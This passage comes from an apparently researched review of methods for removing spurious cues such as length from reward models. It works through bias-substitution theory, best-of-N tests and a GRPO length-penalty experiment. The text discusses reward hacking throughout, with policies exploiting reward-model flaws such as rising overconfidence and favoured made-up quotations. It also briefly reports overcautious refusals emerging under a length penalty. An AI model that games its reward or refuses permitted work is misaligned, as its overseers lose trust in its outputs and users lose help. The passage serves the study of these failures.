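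On GSM8K, the within-prompt correlations between length and score all ended positive. Harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores, as in the first example, so a pooled curve underestimates how much the score rises with length within a problem. Mean accuracy fell from 62.1 to 61.2 percent, mostly because AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points.

The comparison does not establish that editing hidden states is better than correcting scores. Fein and colleagues computed their direction from long and short responses to the same prompt, but fitted the calibration curve to data pooled across prompts. The projection may have done better only because it used within-prompt differences. To test this, one could fit the curve to each response's deviation from the average length and score for its prompt.

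Huang and colleagues let developers adjust the calibration strength by multiplying the curve by a constant before subtracting it, but Lamparth and colleagues also kept that constant at 1 for every model. Interpolating between the correlations in the table suggests that a constant of about 0.7 would bring Skywork-Llama-8B's AlpacaEval correlation near zero, and about 0.3 would do the same for the two Skywork-Qwen models. No positive constant would work for AllenAI-Llama-8B, because the calibration moved its correlation in the wrong direction.

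A correlation near zero is also a poor guide to quality. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest length penalty of any model but a win rate above 50 percent. AllenAI-Llama-8B had almost no length dependence after the projection but the lowest win rate of any model under either method. Its win rate fell below 50 percent both when projection weakened its length penalty and when calibration strengthened it. Either its original penalty was about right, or the win rate is too noisy to tell. Lamparth and colleagues warn that changing the length of the selected responses can itself affect the length-controlled win rate.

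### What selection leaves untested

These tests cover one cue and one small policy. Fein and colleagues reported quality at only one value of N, so it's unclear whether the projection helps more as selection becomes stronger. They also did not measure whether the selected responses became more confident, more flattering or more heavily formatted, which would have shown whether another cue had replaced length.

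Best-of-N also doesn't change the policy, so it can exploit a flaw in the reward model only if the policy already writes responses that trigger it. The same limit applies to the best-of-N tests of the sycophancy penalty and the searches with adjusted step scores. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that an edited reward model greatly overrates. With 64 responses per prompt, the phrase would appear for only about 0.6 percent of prompts, so average quality would barely change. In reinforcement learning, each high score for the phrase makes the policy more likely to use it, and it could eventually appear in most responses.

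Training also depends on the size of score differences, while best-of-N uses only the ranking. The hedging edit narrowed the score gaps in Skywork-Llama-8B, so a policy trained on the edited model with the same KL penalty would stay closer to its starting point.

*Unlocking the Critic* gives an example of a policy exploiting the length dependence that remains after a correction. Training a policy directly on the uncorrected score made its responses 35.2 percent shorter, while training on the score with the full correction for length made them 33.6 percent longer.

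## Whether a policy trained on a corrected reward exploits it less

No one seems to have published an experiment that edits the internals of a trained reward model and then trains a policy against that model with reinforcement learning. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and report none, although a survey of that size could easily miss one. The closest experiments correct the reward model's score without changing its internals. Huang and colleagues used length-calibrated scores to choose training pairs for DPO, and Lamparth and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a length penalty.

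Predictions about internal edits therefore rest on theory and these related experiments. The main worry is bias substitution, in which removing one cue leads the policy to exploit another without improving true quality. Fein and colleagues suggest that biases such as sycophancy are hard to remove with single-direction edits because cues correlate with quality and with one another, so an edit may redirect the bias instead.

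### The policy that training aims for

Maximizing the reward minus β times the KL divergence has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one scores a point higher. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring answer e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. Real training runs stop short of this optimum but move the policy toward it.

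It also shows that as 1/β rises from zero, the average amount of a cue in the policy's answers initially changes at a rate equal to the cue's covariance with the reward across the starting model's answers to the same prompt. A cue can therefore become more common even if the reward gives it no weight, as long as it tends to occur with something the reward favors.

### An example with length and confidence

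Suppose the starting model's answers vary in length and confidence. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5. The negative sign is plausible, since Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that models hedge and elaborate more when they are uncertain. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two cues, with weights c, the optimal policy's density is proportional to

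exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + cᵀy/β),

where y holds the two cues and Σ is their covariance matrix. Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution with the same covariance and a mean of Σc/β.

With weights (1, 1), each cue gains 1 from its own bonus and loses 0.5 from the other's, so the mean moves to (0.5, 0.5)/β. Removing the length bonus changes the weights to (0, 1) and moves the mean to (−0.5, 1)/β. Confidence now rises twice as much as before, because the length bonus no longer favors long answers, which tend to hedge. Length falls below its starting level, even though the reward no longer depends on it, because confident answers tend to be short.

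The table gives the shift in each cue, multiplied by β, for several edit strengths.

| Edit strength α | Reward weights | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (1, 1) | +0.5 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | +0.75 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | +1.00 |
| 1.5 | (−0.5, 1) | −1.0 | +1.25 |
| 2.5 | (−1.5, 1) | −2.0 | +1.75 |

A half-strength edit is enough to keep length at its starting level. Strengths above 1 make the substitution worse, which is a concern for *HARVE* (Liu et al.), which uses such strengths throughout.

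The result depends on the sign of the correlation. With a correlation of +0.5 instead of −0.5, the unedited reward shifts the cues by (1.5, 1.5)/β, and removing the length bonus reduces this to (0.5, 1)/β, so both cues increase less. Real cues may be correlated in either direction. Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing a user's bad behavior tend to be shorter, but they also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy that learned to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also increased the other. A developer has to measure the correlation in the answers of the policy in question.

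### How closely a projection matches the theory

The standard correction in Lamparth and colleagues' theory subtracts g·φ from the score, where g is the fitted coefficient (linear reliance) of the cue φ. On the data used for the fit, this sets the cue's coefficient to zero and leaves the other measured cues' coefficients unchanged.

An internal projection instead subtracts α(w·p)(p·h), and p·h may not measure the cue cleanly. If the contrast pairs differ only in length, the direction in the example is (1, 0) and the two corrections agree. But if a developer contrasts the starting model's long answers with its short ones, the difference of means points along (1, −0.5), because the long answers also hedge more. Projecting this direction out of the head (1, 1) leaves (0.6, 1.2), and the trained policy's mean moves to (0, 0.9)/β.

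With this projection, the edited score has no covariance with length among the starting model's answers, so optimization leaves the average length unchanged, which the standard correction doesn't do. Confidence still inflates by 0.9/β, compared with 0.5/β for the unedited reward. Choosing the direction from the policy's own answers therefore prevents the length overshoot but only slightly reduces the substitution.

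Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the projection used by Fein and colleagues removes a direction in the hidden state, not the cue itself. They include this projection under a broader definition of correction, which covers any edit that brings the targeted coefficient closer to zero. Their classification of outcomes applies to these edits, but their guarantee about the other coefficients does not. A projection may not meet even the broader definition on every dataset. Removing the length direction found in math problems raised the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2 in four of five models.

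### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards, with the same starting model and β. They check whether true quality changed and whether the average amount of any untargeted spurious cue changed.

| True quality | Other spurious cues unchanged | Another spurious cue changed |
|---|---|---|
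| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In a contaminated success, the policy improves overall because the targeted cue was very harmful, but a new bias grows unnoticed. This outcome is the easiest to mistake for a clean result.

Lamparth and colleagues propose training policies on rewards corrected at several partial strengths to find out whether overcorrection comes from too strong an edit or from lost information. If some partial correction beats the unedited reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the cue carried information about quality that rescaling can't recover.

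The outcome can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that includes the square of a cue, so the reward's slope differs between low and high values of the cue. With the same reward and starting policy, fitting the correction to data centered on zero gave a coefficient of +1.0 and led to harmful substitution, while fitting it to data centered on −1.5 gave a coefficient of −1.4 and led to contaminated success.

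### What scores on a fixed test set can't establish

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on fixed answers can certify a correction. In their proof, the true reward equals quality, and the reward model adds up length, confidence and quality. The correction removes length. Length, confidence and quality are uncorrelated in the test answers, and only the starting policy varies.

The table lists the four starting policies in the proof. The third row uses a correlation of 0.25 between length and quality as an example, but the proof allows any positive correlation below 0.5. The last two columns show the effects of the correction, multiplied by β.

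| Outcome | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Contaminated success | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The test answers and both reward functions are identical in all four cases, so every benchmark gives the same result for all four. Adding more test answers or cues doesn't help distinguish them.

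However, most people wouldn't call the third row substitution, because the correction reduces the inflation of confidence from 1.5/β to 1/β. It counts because the definition covers any change in another cue, including a decrease. The theorem still holds, since changing the correlation from +0.5 to −0.5 makes confidence rise by 0.5/β and leaves the rest of the proof intact. But a classification meant to detect new exploitation should distinguish increases in a cue from decreases.

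A more serious limitation is that the result depends entirely on varying the starting policy. The outcome depends on correlations in that policy's answers, and the benchmark contains no information about them. The theorem therefore shows that a benchmark score can't certify an edit for every policy, but it leaves open whether a developer with a specific starting policy can learn something without training.

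Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this. If the test set consists of the starting policy's own answers and β is known, an evaluator can weight each answer by exp(R/β), normalized for its prompt, and estimate what the optimal policy would do. This works well only when the policy doesn't move far. If training shifts a normally distributed reward by one standard deviation, 10,000 weighted answers are about as informative as 3,700 drawn directly from the optimal policy. If it shifts the reward by three standard deviations, they are about as informative as one, because nearly all the weight falls on a few extreme answers.

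Benchmark accuracy is useful for screening reward models, even though it doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with increasing amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between a model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. These reward models differed in label noise, however, and the relationship may be weaker for edits that target a single cue.

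### What evidence would be enough

A second theorem states that the outcome can be identified from the two optimal policies, given the true reward and a list of spurious cues. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what to measure, namely the change in true quality and in each untargeted cue.

Both are hard to obtain outside tasks with known answers. Nobody has the true reward for an essay, and a judge that shares the reward model's preferences will miss the same flaws. No list of cues is complete, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the cues measured. Averages can also miss changes. If half of a policy's answers became overconfident and the other half underconfident, average confidence might not change.

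Real data can't show that a change is exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues by default ignore changes within the margin of error. The result therefore depends on sample size, since a trivial change could be detected in a large study and count as substitution. Testing many cues also adds false alarms. With ten independent cues tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of flagging at least one when none has changed is 40 percent. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms in order to miss fewer real cases, and they suggest thresholds based on the size of the change for comparing reward models.

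### Why the scale of the reward matters

Dividing every score by four doesn't affect best-of-N, but in the formula for the optimal policy it has the same effect as multiplying β by four. In the example with length and confidence, every shift would be a quarter as large.

The hedging edit cut the gap between Skywork-Llama-8B's scores for right and wrong answers by about three-quarters. A policy trained with the edited reward model might therefore exploit every cue less, including cues the edit did not target, but it would also gain less real quality.

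Removing a cue can also increase the spread of the reward if the cue had been offsetting others. In one example from Lamparth and colleagues, removing a cue with a weight of 0.5 raises the reward's standard deviation from 1.12 to 1.41. Training on that corrected reward would push the policy harder than training on the original.

Rescaling the edited reward can reverse the edit's apparent effect on another cue. When length and confidence have a correlation of +0.5, removing the length bonus lowers the inflation of confidence from 1.5/β to 1/β. But the edit reduces the standard deviation of the reward from √3 to 1. Multiplying the edited reward by √3 restores the original spread and raises the inflation of confidence to about 1.73/β, which is higher than without the edit. PPO implementations often standardize rewards within each batch, so the same edit could help or hurt depending on the training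 code.

The original example, with a correlation of −0.5, doesn't have this problem. The edit leaves the reward's standard deviation at 1 and the KL divergence from the starting model at 0.5/β², so the doubling of confidence is a real substitution and not an effect of scale.

### Reinforcement learning with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that Fein and colleagues had edited. Here the reward model stayed unedited, and the correction was an external penalty:

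R' = R − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

The experiment had four training runs at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. Each run took 600 steps, with groups of four answers and a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

The policies then answered general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that each answer was right. The AUC in the table measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

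| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

With the larger penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Training without the penalty caused neither problem. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Sycophancy showed no consistent change.

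Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. It meets their definition because a spurious cue changed and true quality fell, but the evidence that optimization moved from length to confidence is indirect. They did not measure whether the reward model favored confident answers more strongly among the trained policy's outputs, which they propose as a follow-up. Stated confidence also rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in overconfidence comes from the policy being wrong more often.

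The loss of accuracy might have another cause. The 95 percent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52, which is so wide for 1,000 questions per run that the four runs must have differed considerably. Lamparth and colleagues did not count refusals. They think an increase in refusals is unlikely, partly because the grader compared answers with the correct ones, but a refusal would count as wrong in that comparison, so it doesn't rule out an increase.

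Harm appeared clearly only with the larger penalty, which went well beyond removing a length bias and created a strong preference for short answers. Reinforcement learning without a penalty had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. The smaller penalty brought the average to 188, close to the starting model's 192, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were not clearly distinguishable from chance. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered an answer's score by 8 points, or two-fifths of this reward model's average gap between right and wrong answers on RewardBench 2.

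The experiment shows that correcting one cue can harm a policy in ways that standard checks miss, but it doesn't measure the effect of internal edits. The reward head's weight on the direction sets the size of a full-strength projection, so for Skywork-Llama-8B the projection would probably push toward brevity much less than the larger penalty did. In best-of-64 selection, the projection removed only about a third of the correlation between score and length. But a projection may remove information about quality that a token-count penalty leaves in place.

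Other work on length penalties gives some support for substitution. Lamparth and colleagues cite PPO runs with a penalty of the same form on three other policies, where the win rate still declined late in training. The remaining flaw was overcautious refusals, though the researchers only gave examples and did not compare how often penalized and unpenalized policies refused in this way. An independent audit also suggests that a policy could exploit many other cues in Skywork-Llama-8B. Of 17 candidate properties, the reward model favored 10 that a stronger language model rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from a named official.

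### What 30 papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers for the evidence that their second theorem requires, and none had all of it. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of the methods, and in two of these cases the evidence comes from their own best-of-N tests. Another twelve papers report better policies but don't measure enough other cues to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen either don't measure the effect on policy quality or can't separate it from other changes.

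Three of the surveyed methods use the internals of a finished reward model, and each falls into a different group. The length projection of Fein and colleagues is among the five because quality rose for four reward models but fell for a fifth. Causal Reward Adjustment is among the twelve because it improved search in every setting that Song and colleagues tried. The sycophancy penalty of Papadatos and Freedman is among the thirteen because they did not measure the quality of the selected feedback.

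The survey is stronger evidence that measurements are missing than that the methods failed. Its standard for success is also strict, since any detectable change in another spurious cue disqualifies a result. The most important gap may be that none of the papers measured the resulting policies' confidence, even though penalizing length is likely to discourage hedging and reward models often favor confident answers.

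### A checklist for testing corrections

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run, and reporting changes in true quality and in at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Researchers should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction and repeat the test with starting policies from at least two model families. When a correction targets several cues, they should say whether they removed the cues together or one at a time, since the results can differ.

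By this standard, the best-of-64 test by Fein and colleagues still lacks a second starting policy and measurements of other cues. Both would be easy to add, because the other cues can be measured in the answers already sampled and scored, and testing a second policy requires no training.

Best-of-N would be closer to reinforcement learning if the evaluator chose an answer at random, with probability proportional to exp(R/β), instead of always keeping the top one. As the number of samples grows, this reproduces the optimal policy for that β, as Lamparth and colleagues note, so it also responds to changes in the reward's scale, which ordinary best-of-N ignores. But with a few dozen samples, it would still miss answers that the starting model almost never writes.
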